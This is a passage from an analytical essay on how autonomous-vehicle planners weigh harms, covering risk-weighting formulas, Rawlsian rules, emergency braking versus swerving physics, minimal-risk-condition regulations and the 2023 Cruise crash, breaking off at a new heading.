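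The alternative planner in that paper estimates how predictable the car's movements are to others. In one simulation, it merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. Compared with a planner that counted only the car's perspective, one that counted everyone's reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% over 683 scenarios, but raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. A planner that ignored the car's own risk did worst overall. These figures also come from the planner's own risk model. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage.

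### Vetoes and the worst-placed person

A designer can also forbid some actions outright instead of giving everything a weight. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues took this approach in an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. The governor acts only when the robot's other software proposes lethal force. It checks the proposal against prohibitions from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking cultural landmarks, and checks whether the rules of engagement require force. If a prohibition applies or nothing requires force, the governor blocks the attack and the robot continues its mission. Otherwise, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage.

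A veto suits an armed robot because the robot can hold its fire, whereas a moving car has no equivalent option. A governor could forbid the car to overtake a cyclist as long as it could stay behind, but if the governor forbade every path, the car would still be moving along one of them. The Munich planner therefore ranks its paths by validity and can exceed its cap when it has to, which makes the cap a strong preference rather than a prohibition.

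Leben's Rawlsian rule favours the person with the worst chance of survival, without using weights or vetoes. Danaher (2017), in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars*, explains the steps with a car that can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve and hit a wall. Anyone who isn't hit has a 99% chance of survival. Each pedestrian has a 5% chance if the car brakes, and the passenger has a 1% chance if it swerves.

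The car finds the lowest chance of survival under each action and chooses the action where that chance is highest. The lowest chance is 5% for braking and 1% for swerving, so the car brakes. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest chances, and so on. If they tie on every chance, it picks one at random.

In this example, braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03. The procedure has the car brake, which adds almost three expected deaths but raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points. If the pedestrians had the 1% chance and the passenger the 5% chance, the car would swerve. Danaher reports Leben's reply that any moral rule produces strange results when followed consistently. That is a fair point against anyone who demands a rule with no strange results, but this result depends on a difference in survival chances that no car could measure.

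Leben's rule does better when the injuries are unequal. Gibea and Uszkai's *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* describes a car that could keep one pedestrian out of hospital by exposing its five occupants to a few bruises. Leben's rule protects the pedestrian, whereas a rule that counted injured people would not. A weighted formula could also protect the pedestrian by giving bruises very little weight, without accepting three extra deaths in the other case.

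### Values in planners that learn

Developers of planners that learn to drive choose training examples and rewards instead of writing down weights for harms. Training can still include a formula, as in the 2025 reinforcement-learning project that penalised unequal risk.

Goodall points out that a driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision, and that a network trained on recordings of such driving would copy what people do rather than what they think is right. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, argues that a system that learns from human judgments also copies human biases, such as a preference for familiar people. Copying human drivers is therefore not a neutral choice, and developers need a moral view about which data matter before training starts.

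Gibea and Uszkai propose that cars learn from good drivers instead of average ones. They use Aristotle's term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to judge what a particular situation requires. They don't think a car can have this wisdom, because it cannot act for moral reasons, but they think it could behave as if it did after training on carefully chosen examples from idealised local drivers. For instance, a car in Thessaloniki would learn to drive less aggressively than one in Bucharest because Thessaloniki has more mopeds and scooters.

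One of their examples is a road in Bucharest where cars queue to turn right. Some drivers use the next lane and cut across near the junction. Drivers in the queue may see this as cheating, but no rule gives either group priority. The authorities eventually put up a barrier that lets the second group merge freely. A car trained only on drivers who stayed in the queue would have learned a habit that the city later decided against.

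This is a good argument for learning from local practice, but it has little bearing on how to weigh injuries. Gibea and Uszkai call their examples non-moral dilemmas and report no experiments. Their method also depends on people to decide which drivers are wise. If these people prefer drivers who leave cyclists a lot of room, the car will probably leave them a lot of room too. Their choice of drivers then has much the same effect as putting a weight on the cyclist's safety, but nobody has to state how large that weight is.

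Some planners could use a language model to describe the scene and reason about what to do. Values could then also come from the text the model learned from, the human ratings used to adjust it and the developer's written instructions. An instruction to "give cyclists plenty of room" is easy to understand but doesn't specify a distance. Such a planner can explain itself in ordinary language, but that may not be enough to achieve Goodall's third phase. The explanation is another output of the model, and investigators would have to test whether it describes the real cause of the car's path.

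Developers could also add a separate check on the paths a learned planner proposes. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates paths against the reasons of the people they affect, including cyclists, drivers and policymakers. These groups may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently, so somebody still has to decide how much weight each group's reasons get.

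### Whether machines should reason about ethics at all

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the whole project of giving machines moral reasoning. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons about moral questions without direct human input, in a way that goes beyond safety and security. They examine six reasons for building such robots, find all of them inadequate, and argue that companies should not develop them for sale until somebody offers better ones.

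One of the six reasons is that robots will inevitably enter situations where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that being in such a situation is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Lives can depend on Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator makes the decisions.

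Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the argument that robots should have moral reasoning to prevent them from harming people, because engineers already prevent harm by other means. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If a machine is too complex to predict, its makers can restrict where it operates.

These arguments apply only partly to cars. Restricting a car's operating conditions is often better than giving it moral reasoning. But a car that moves away from a cyclist may move towards a lorry, whereas a lawnmower guard protects one person without endangering another. The comparison with Corti also fails when a driverless car has to act before any person could answer.

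The Munich planner probably isn't an artificial moral agent in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's sense. It calculates a score from principles that its designers chose, and it can't evaluate them. Someone could accept everything van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue and still want a car to use such a formula as a safety feature that takes several people into account.

Their critics dispute both the definition and the conclusion. In a joint reply, the machine ethics researchers Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019) also count machines designed to avoid unethical consequences as artificial moral agents. By that definition, even a car that always brakes for obstacles would qualify, and a ban on selling artificial moral agents would make little sense. Other philosophers argue that, on balance, there is more reason to develop such machines responsibly than not to, or that companies should be free to sell them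 unless there is a good reason to stop them. Much of this dispute is about what should be called moral. When judging a planner, it matters more whether its calculation gives better results than a simpler rule would.

### Uncertain estimates and untested weights

The Munich planner includes uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not errors in detecting them, locating them or controlling the car. In the three-person example, if the exposed person's risk on path B is really a fifth higher, 0.06 rather than 0.05, the two paths have the same total risk, and a larger error would give the other path the lower total.

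Supporters of weighted formulas can reasonably reply that if two paths have nearly the same score, choosing the wrong one does little damage by the formula's own standard. This reply does not work for Leben's procedure, because a small error in estimating one person's chance of survival can lead to several more deaths. The reply also fails when the errors all go in one direction. If a harm model consistently underestimates injuries to cyclists, every car that uses it will pass them slightly too closely.

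Better data will not settle what the weights should be. Geisslinger and colleagues leave them open, hoping for a social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individual users might choose their own. But if passengers could reduce the weight on other people's risk, many might recreate the selfish planner that Geisslinger and colleagues set out to improve on, and the cyclist outside would have no say. Even equal weights are not neutral, because the terms are on different scales. In the three-person example, average risk is about 0.02, while the greatest possible harm on path A is 0.5.

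Testing the weights on real roads would require an enormous amount of driving. Goodall cites a calculation, based on American figures for 2009, that a car would have to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver. For fatal crashes, the distance rises to 300 million miles. Comparing two planners that cause the same number of deaths but distribute them differently could require even more driving. Developers therefore depend on simulations, which often assume that other road users don't react to the car.

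Leaving the weights unwritten does not fully solve any of these problems. A learned planner might handle uncertain estimates better, because it can respond directly to sensor data without first calculating a harm score for each person, but it still cannot respond to a pedestrian its sensors miss. Disagreement about the weights also remains and becomes harder to see. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a neural network, where investigators might find it only by studying crash trends over a long period.

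Testing is difficult in both cases, but a written formula is easier to adjust and check. Anyone with the code can run the same scene with one weight changed and see how the chosen path changes. A calculation on paper was enough to show the effects of the safe bystanders and the exponent. With a learned planner, developers can vary the scene and see how the car responds, but if it passes cyclists too closely, they have to change the training and then check whether the rest of its driving has changed too.

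## Emergency braking as the default

The simplest alternative to weighing harms is a default response, usually braking as hard as possible in a straight line. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, said that the answer to driving dilemmas is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall quoted the remark, found that very few writers had mentioned this solution, and worked out a full argument for it.

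Davnall considers a well-maintained car that will have a collision whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. Each action would hit a different person or object, but not another vehicle. Davnall concludes that the car should brake in a straight line, whoever is ahead of it. The argument excludes brake failure, which the Moral Machine assumed, because modern brakes rarely fail without warning and an automated car can monitor its own.

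### Grip, skids and missing information

The argument starts with how tyres grip the road. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily still, so static friction holds it there. If braking and steering together need more force than static friction can supply, the tyre starts to slide, and sliding friction is weaker. Davnall compares this limit to a budget that braking and steering share. A car that swerves sharply must therefore either brake less, and hit anything in its path at a higher speed, or exceed the limit and skid.

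A skidding car is harder for other people to avoid because they cannot tell where it will go. It may also spin and hit something side-on, whereas car makers design the front to absorb a crash and soften the blow to a pedestrian. Davnall cites figures showing that an impact at 30 mph (48 km/h) kills the driver in 3% of frontal crashes but in 25% of crashes into the driver's side. At 40 mph, the figures are 17% and 85%.

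A swerve might still be justified if it spared many more people, but the car would have to predict that reliably. Its sensors detect a crowd from the side and may miss people standing behind others. They cannot show how badly a particular person would be injured, and collecting personal details in advance to estimate this would mean monitoring everyone near a road all the time. The people ahead may also jump into the path of the swerve, and a hidden ditch or loose surface could make the car roll over.

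Davnall extends this reasoning to an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, when the only person nearby steps in front of it. Even then, Davnall argues, the car's estimates of its grip and of the ground beside the road would be too uncertain to justify swerving. This claim is much stronger than the original, because here the swerve might hit nobody.

### Stopping distance and the friction circle

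Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and that the friction coefficient *μ* is 0.8, a reasonable figure for a dry road. With *g* as the acceleration due to gravity, full braking slows the car by *μg*, or 7.85 metres per second every second. Leaving out reaction time, the stopping distance is:

*v*² / (2*μg*) = 13.9² / (2 × 7.85) ≈ 12.3 m

If the obstacle is 10 metres away, the car hits it at about 22 km/h. On Rosén and Sander's risk curve, an adult pedestrian hit at that speed has a 0.7% risk of dying, compared with 8.3% at 50 km/h.

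Davnall writes that the braking and steering forces are added together, but they act at right angles, so they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

(braking force)² + (steering force)² ≤ (*μ* × weight on the tyres)²

Engineers call this limit the friction circle. The table below shows its effect on the car at 50 km/h if we treat the car as a single point and the forces as constant.

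| Share of grip used for steering | Share left for braking | Forward speed after 10 m | Sideways movement after 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 22 km/h | 0 m |
| 30% | 95% | 24 km/h | 1.1 m |
| 60% | 80% | 30 km/h | 1.9 m |
| 80% | 60% | 36 km/h | 2.2 m |
| 100% | 0% | 50 km/h | 2.0 m |

Gentle steering reduces the available braking very little, and only a sharp swerve uses most of the tyres' grip. A car can also move further sideways if it brakes a little while steering, because it takes longer to cover the 10 metres.

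### When a swerve can clear the obstacle

To pass an obstacle directly ahead, a car might have to move about its own width, 1.8 metres, to one side. If it uses all its grip for steering, this takes:

√(2 × 1.8 / 7.85) ≈ 0.68 s

At 50 km/h the car covers 9.4 metres in that time, which is less than its stopping distance. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed.

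| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 1.8 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.4 m | 5.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 9.4 m |
| 70 km/h | 24.1 m | 13.2 m |
| 100 km/h | 49.2 m | 18.8 m |

The two distances are equal at roughly 38 km/h. Above that speed, a swerve can clear some obstacles that braking cannot. Human drivers seem to act on this. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) summarises research reporting that they tend to swerve into the next lane if there is a workable escape path.

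Davnall is wrong that straight-line braking always gives the lowest impact speed, since a successful swerve avoids the impact. But at 50 km/h, swerving has this advantage only if the obstacle appears between 9.4 and 12.3 metres ahead, a 2.9-metre range that the car covers in 0.2 seconds.

The calculation also overstates the advantage of swerving. If the steering takes 0.2 seconds longer than the brakes to reach full force, the car needs 12.2 metres to swerve, and almost all the advantage over braking is gone. The car must also straighten up. It is moving sideways at about 19 km/h as it passes the obstacle, and by the time it has stopped moving sideways it is 3.6 metres from its original line, a full lane away. If the road has room for only 1.8 metres of sideways movement, the car has to start straightening before it reaches the obstacle. It then needs 13.3 metres, and swerving takes less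 distance than braking only above about 54 km/h.

A car that uses all its grip to steer enters its new path at its original speed. Suppose five pedestrians are 10 metres ahead and a sixth is standing where the car would swerve. If the car brakes, it hits all five at 22 km/h, for 0.035 expected deaths. If it swerves without braking, it hits only one person, but at 50 km/h, which more than doubles the expected deaths to 0.083.

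Physics alone doesn't show that braking is always better than swerving. If the car used 60% of its grip for steering and the rest for braking, it would hit the one pedestrian at about 33 km/h, causing 0.02 expected deaths, slightly fewer than if it braked for the five. The case against this swerve depends on the car's uncertainty about who is in its path. The advantage disappears if two of the five turn out to be a sign and a bin, or if a second pedestrian is hidden behind the first.

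### Evasive steering in tests and in current cars

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated a truck blocking a T-junction. On a road with good grip, evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions, compared with 45% for emergency braking alone. The average impact speed was about 9 km/h with steering and 18.9 km/h with braking. With one second's warning on a very slippery road (friction coefficient below 0.3), the car could not avoid the truck at any speed tested.

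These percentages are a poor guide to real crashes. Arab and colleagues report that braking alone avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h, but a car at that speed needs only 0.8 seconds' warning to stop, according to their own formula. The result must come from the mix of cases or from weak simulated braking. They varied speed, warning time, friction and the width of the gap, but did not vary whether there was a person in the gap.

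Track tests provide better evidence. For *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (2026), Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues drove a test car at about 50 km/h towards a pedestrian dummy that, in some runs, emerged from behind an obstruction. The closer the obstruction was to the lane, the later the car detected the dummy. Braking avoided more collisions than steering when there was no obstruction or it was 2 metres from the lane. Steering avoided more when the obstruction was 1.5 metres away, and at 1 metre almost every run ended in a collision.

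The tests suited steering because the car would have hit the dummy with its front corner, so a small sideways movement was enough to miss it. By the same calculation as before, a car that has to move only half a metre does better by swerving at any speed above about 20 km/h. The car also stayed in its lane, so it avoided much of the danger that Davnall describes.

In tests by Tolksdorf and colleagues, whenever steering failed to avoid the pedestrian dummy, the dummy hit the side of the car instead of the front. Davnall treats side impacts as more dangerous, but relies on figures for people inside a struck car. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite crash data in which pedestrians who hit the side of a car, a metre behind its front, were killed or seriously injured about half as often as those hit by the front. A real pedestrian might also have stopped walking, which the dummy could not do.

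The main weakness was false alarms. When the dummy passed just in front of the car but wasn't on a collision course, the car made an emergency manoeuvre in half the runs. Tolksdorf and colleagues had tuned the car to be cautious, and think this makes it safer overall. A needless swerve probably does little harm within an empty lane, but could cause a crash if the car crosses a lane marking.

Emergency steering is already available as a driver-assistance feature. Transport Canada's *Automatic emergency steering* explains that some systems add to the driver's steering while others act even if the driver does nothing, and that drivers can override them by turning the wheel. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, defines automatic emergency steering alongside automatic emergency braking.

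Emergency steering systems differ in how far they may steer. My Car Does What's *Automatic Emergency Steering*, a guide for drivers, describes a feature that steers into open space in another lane when there is no time to brake. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) is stricter and forbids an emergency steering system to leave the road, cross a lane marking in an avoidance manoeuvre or steer the car into another road user. On a side with no lane marking, the car may move at most 0.75 metres. A system that meets these rules can steer to save someone, but only into space that already belongs to the car or that nobody else is likely to need.

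### Vehicles behind and vehicles approaching

Davnall limits the firm conclusion to crashes that involve one vehicle. The hardest exception is Nyholm and Smids's example of an oncoming truck, which will hit the car with great force even if the car stops completely. Davnall accepts that if the truck is far enough away and the kerb is low, the car may do better to mount the kerb and then stop. Braking is still unlikely to make matters worse, since a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck driver has more room to recover.

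Braking directly increases the risk of a rear-end collision. Davnall imagines a tarpaulin blowing in front of a car that a large truck is following too closely. The car would do best to brake gently and drive into the tarpaulin, but to do this it must judge which objects are safe to hit. Mistaking a child in a loose coat for a tarpaulin would be far worse than a rear-end collision.

Davnall argues that rear-end collisions usually happen at low impact speeds, because both vehicles are travelling at about the same speed when braking starts. This is too optimistic if the driver behind reacts slowly. Suppose a truck is 5 metres behind the car, both are travelling at 50 km/h, and the truck driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car brakes fully, the truck hits it with a speed difference of about 30 km/h. The car's passengers could suffer whiplash, even though the law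 would normally blame the truck driver.

For these cases, Davnall claims only that an emergency-stop policy is "at least good enough to be worth considering". The claim is reasonable for city traffic, where pedestrians are common and speeds are low, but weaker on a motorway, where there are few pedestrians, stopping distances are long, and heavy vehicles often follow close behind.

### The tradeoff inside a braking rule

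A braking rule still involves an ethical tradeoff, because it settles in advance that the vehicle will hit the person ahead at reduced speed, will not swerve toward people beside the road, and will put people behind it at some extra risk.

The car's designers must also decide how sensitive the trigger for emergency braking should be. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations in which other road users crossed the car's path. The car braked needlessly in 1.12% of harmless cases and failed to brake in 24.2% of avoidable collisions. A more sensitive trigger would probably protect more people who cross the road but expose following drivers to more sudden stops.

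A vehicle can also fail to carry out a simple rule properly. In one group of tests in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), an automated vehicle reacted within 1.5 seconds in 82 of 102 collisions, but usually decelerated at no more than 0.5 m/s², about a sixteenth of what its tyres could manage on a dry road.

In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) makes the strongest moral case for settling the matter in advance, arguing that a car should swerve only if doing so puts nobody else at more than a negligible risk. In one example, a motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps a red light, and the car can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist in a cycle lane. The passenger has done nothing wrong, so hitting the motorcycle cannot be justified by blaming everyone on it. But the cyclist is where cyclists should be, and Lawlor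 thinks the car must stay out of the cycle lane even if two people die instead of one.

This makes the roads more predictable. People who stay on the pavement keep some control over their own safety, whereas a car that minimised deaths could drive into them to avoid five strangers who had run into the road. Lawlor suggests that this protection might also encourage people to be careful, but gives no evidence of how large the effect would be. Davnall adds that a car which brakes in its lane does what other road users expect and gives its makers a reasonable legal defence.

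Staying in lane can lead to far more expected deaths than swerving. In Lawlor's version of the truck example, staying in lane carries a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each of the five passengers a 40% chance of dying. Swerving carries a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian. Staying in lane therefore leads to 1.8 expected deaths and swerving to 0.01, yet Lawlor says the car should stay in lane. Lawlor supports this by comparing swerving to a surgeon performing a procedure with a 1% risk of death on an unwilling patient to save five others.

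That comparison is too weak to justify a difference of 180 to one. A surgeon can ask for consent, while traffic constantly imposes small risks on pedestrians without their consent. A much better reason to stay in lane is that the car's estimate of 1% could be badly wrong. Lawlor stipulates that nobody knows how accurate these probabilities are, but does not base the argument on this.

In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, the legal scholar Smith proposes giving weights to a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane. Smith would accept some failures in return for a system simple enough to introduce sooner. The proposal also allows an exception when the car can steer into clear space, which Lawlor would permit too.

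How reliably a car must find clear space before swerving depends on the harm it does when it is wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies, a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the cars brake, about seven of these pedestrians die. If they swerve at full grip, all 1,000 escape, but any car that has overlooked somebody in its new path hits that person at 50 km/h. Swerving saves lives overall only if this happens in fewer than about 8% of cases, and skids, oncoming traffic and false alarms lower that limit further. A company that cannot show its cars meet this standard should make them brake and stay in their lane.

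## Stopping in a minimal risk condition

After an emergency stop, a car whose brakes and sensors still work can drive on once the road is clear. A car may be unable to continue if a sensor has failed, or if it has reached the edge of its operating conditions with nobody inside to take over. It then has to end its journey in a minimal risk condition. How safe this condition is depends on where the car stops, how it gets there and how long it stays, although engineers often treat it as the safe response to anything the software cannot handle.

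### What the definitions cover

SAE International's 2021 standard defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The 2018 edition did not require the vehicle to be stationary. According to the standard's notes, the system may stop in its current path, manoeuvre out of the traffic, or drive back to its depot.

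The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles has a very similar definition. It also defines the minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that brings the vehicle to this state, as "aimed at minimising risks in traffic". A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), rewrote several other definitions but did not change these two or the requirements for the manoeuvre.

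Both definitions require only that stopping reduce the risk of a crash, not that it minimize that risk. They also leave out every harm other than a crash. A car that breaks down across the exit of a fire station meets both definitions because it is stable, stopped and unlikely to hit anything, even though it could harm people outside traffic by delaying a fire engine.

Stopping works best in places like car parks. The 2026 amendment adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. If the car is damaged or detects misuse, it must go directly to the minimal risk condition. From 30 km/h, even fairly gentle braking stops it within 9 metres, and any car behind is also moving slowly. On a motorway, the same instruction could leave passengers in a stationary car with lorries approaching at 90 km/h.

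### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". Some of the older wording remained until shortly before adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records a 12 May proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate because a car that stops in a live lane may have reduced the danger but has rarely minimised it.

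AUTOCRYPT explains that a car that relies on a person to take over must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if that person is unavailable or doesn't respond. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an amendment that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in September 2026. Under it, the car would also skip the handover and stop by itself whenever a person had too little time to take control.

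The rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how, or where it should end up. Draft guidance fills part of the gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the drafters expect the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. They give four examples of where it might stop:

- in its lane
- on the shoulder
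- off the highway, after taking an exit
- in the nearest parking space

The guidance does not rank these places, and the choice is expected to vary with the situation and the vehicle's abilities. An earlier draft suggested that cars that rely on a person to take over would handle the fallback differently from those that don't. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the experts removed that explanation because they had not fully explored the differences. In September, a British paper still listed open questions about the definition, the assessment of risk and a vehicle's obligations once it has stopped.

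This looseness is reasonable, because a delivery vehicle on a quiet street and a coach in a tunnel need to stop in different kinds of places. A regulation that named one best place would be wrong for one of them. But the looseness leaves manufacturers to decide how much danger from driving on is acceptable to avoid the danger of standing still.

The rules will also not bind anyone for some time. There are two parallel texts. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that one is a technical standard, which countries such as Canada, China and the United States must first write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for places that approve vehicles before sale, including the European Union and Japan. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules should take effect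 in about a month, but this was too early for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

### From the fault to the recovery crew

The European regulation gives the most detailed public account of the manoeuvre, and the taxi with the failed forward sensor can illustrate it.

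Under the European Commission's rules, a car begins the manoeuvre when a failure prevents the system from performing the whole driving task, when the car reaches the limit of its operating conditions, or after a crash. Passengers must also have a way to request a stop. The British paper adds remote termination, in which somebody elsewhere disables the system. A sensor can fail without warning, but a car that must not drive in heavy rain can monitor the weather and leave the motorway while everything still works. The regulation requires the car to anticipate such limits.

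How serious a fault must be to trigger a stop is also a choice. If a fault does not significantly affect performance, the system may keep driving as long as it responds safely. Treating more faults as serious leaves fewer impaired cars driving but strands more cars in traffic. The valet-parking rules explicitly make one such choice by not requiring a permanent stop when a car briefly loses track of its position and so seems to have left its permitted area.

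The car then has to work out what it can still do. Suppose the taxi's remaining sensors can reliably detect a stationary object only 60 metres ahead, and that it takes half a second to react. With *v* as its speed in metres per second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², it can stop in time if:

0.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4) ≤ 60

The highest speed that satisfies this is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. If the car braked as hard as a dry road allows, it could drive at 97 km/h and still stop within 60 metres, but the drivers behind would have much less time to react. If a failure affects the brakes or steering, the regulation requires the manoeuvre to account for their remaining performance.

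The car must stop in the "safest possible place", taking account of the traffic and the road. The regulation doesn't limit how far an impaired car may drive to reach such a place. It also doesn't specify whose safety counts, although its section on emergencies forbids ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside.

While slowing to a stop, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. Stopping from 100 km/h at this rate takes about seven seconds and 96 metres, roughly twice the distance of full braking on a dry road. The limit protects passengers and the people behind but increases the risk to anyone in front.

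The car must also signal to its passengers and other road users what it is doing, for example with hazard lights. The lights help only if drivers see them early enough. A driver who approaches at 100 km/h, takes two seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 133 metres to stop. A car that has stopped just beyond a bend may therefore still be dangerous, even with its hazard lights on.

Finally, somebody has to get the car moving again or remove it. It may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Until then, an operator on board may have it move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, and a remote operator may do the same if it is safe. Some cars also let a person outside steer them at that speed with a handheld control, but the person must be within 10 metres and able to see the car, which on a motorway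 means standing on or beside the road.

### Three places to stop on a motorway

Suppose the taxi fails in the middle lane of a motorway at 100 km/h. It can brake in its lane, drive 1 kilometre to a point where it can reach the shoulder, or drive 6 kilometres to an exit and park. The total risk of each option is:

(distance driven × risk per kilometre) + (waiting time × risk per minute) + risk to the recovery crew

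The figures below are invented and give expected deaths per million such failures. Each kilometre of impaired driving kills two people ahead of the taxi, such as motorcyclists it detects too late, and one passenger. The taxi then waits 20 minutes for recovery. Waiting in the lane kills 40 passengers and 30 following drivers, while waiting on the shoulder kills three passengers and one following driver. Recovery kills ten rescuers if the taxi is in the lane and eight if it is on the shoulder, where they work a metre or two from moving traffic. Waiting in the parking space adds no risk.

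| Where the taxi stops | Passengers | Following drivers | People ahead | Rescuers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 40.1 | 30 | 0.2 | 10 | 80.3 |
| On the shoulder | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| In a parking space off the motorway | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 18 |

Stopping on the shoulder has the lowest total and is also best for the passengers. Continuing to the exit is better for rescuers and for drivers behind the taxi. Stopping in the lane is best for the motorcyclist ahead but has by far the highest total.

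A company that counts only its passengers, or only people in vehicles, will choose the shoulder. If it thinks a recovery worker's death should count at least 1.4 times as much as anyone else's, it will choose the exit. One possible reason for the extra weight is that the same few workers attend one breakdown after another, while a passenger will probably face this situation once in a lifetime. However, the workers are trained and paid for the job, while the motorcyclist hasn't agreed to take any risk.

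The ranking also depends on facts the car may not know. The exit has the lower total if the wait is longer than 35 minutes, or if the impaired driving is more than a fifth less dangerous than estimated. Stopping in the lane ranks above stopping on the shoulder only if the car can clear the fault and drive off within about 50 seconds, so a taxi that stops in its lane to wait for a remote operator's advice needs that advice very quickly.

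Many cars may fail at once, as in Wuhan. If 100 taxis stop and five crews each need 20 minutes per car, the last car waits 400 minutes. If that car is on the shoulder, its total rises to 91, five times the total for driving to the exit. A car that plans its stop as though only it had failed would make the wrong choice, and its own sensors cannot detect that the rest of the fleet has failed too. The company's control centre could tell it, if the connection still works.

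Stopping in the lane causes over 60 more deaths per million than stopping on the shoulder or at the exit, so engineers can be fairly confident that the car should leave the lane if it can. The choice between the shoulder and the exit changes the total by only three deaths per million, but it determines whether most of the people who die are rescuers or people on the road ahead.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

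A car can also do harm while moving to a better stopping place. The best-documented case is a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, involving a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their reports came out in January 2024.

A human-driven Nissan and the Cruise car were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both moved off while a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

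The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped. Its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some types of collision to clear the road, so the car moved off again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h), before stopping again.

Exponent found that a camera on the car's left side captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because it detected an imbalance between its wheels, and it still had not detected that the woman was underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

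This looks like simply an engineering failure. If the car had detected that a woman was underneath it, there would have been no real tradeoff, because staying still was far better for her and would only have held up traffic. Cruise treated it as an engineering failure too, and in November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after this kind of crash.

But the pull-over was a safety measure. A car that stays in its lane after every minor scrape will block the road and expose people to further collisions, so somebody at Cruise had to decide how likely it must be that moving is safe before the car pulls over. Suppose one stop in 10,000 on such a street leads to a serious injury if the car stays put, and moving with somebody underneath always causes one. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below one in 10,000. After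 a collision with a pedestrian, or with anything that might be one, no car could establish that the chance is that low without checking underneath.

Cars that stayed put by default would sometimes block the road. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a comparable crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its cars had a minor contact every 100,000 miles (an invented figure), a rule of never moving after a contact would leave a car in the road 100 to 1,000 times for each such crash. Most people would think this worthwhile. Even if minor contacts were ten times as common, few would accept a pedestrian being dragged to keep the streets clearer.

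The European rules might not have prevented the crash. After an accident, the system must aim to stop the vehicle and then to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the Cruise car acted in that order. The car may not resume normal operation until its own checks or an operator confirm that it is safe, but pulling over isn't normal operation, and this car's own checks had failed. A clearer rule would forbid any movement after a possible collision with a person until somebody had looked.

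### In the way of emergency crews

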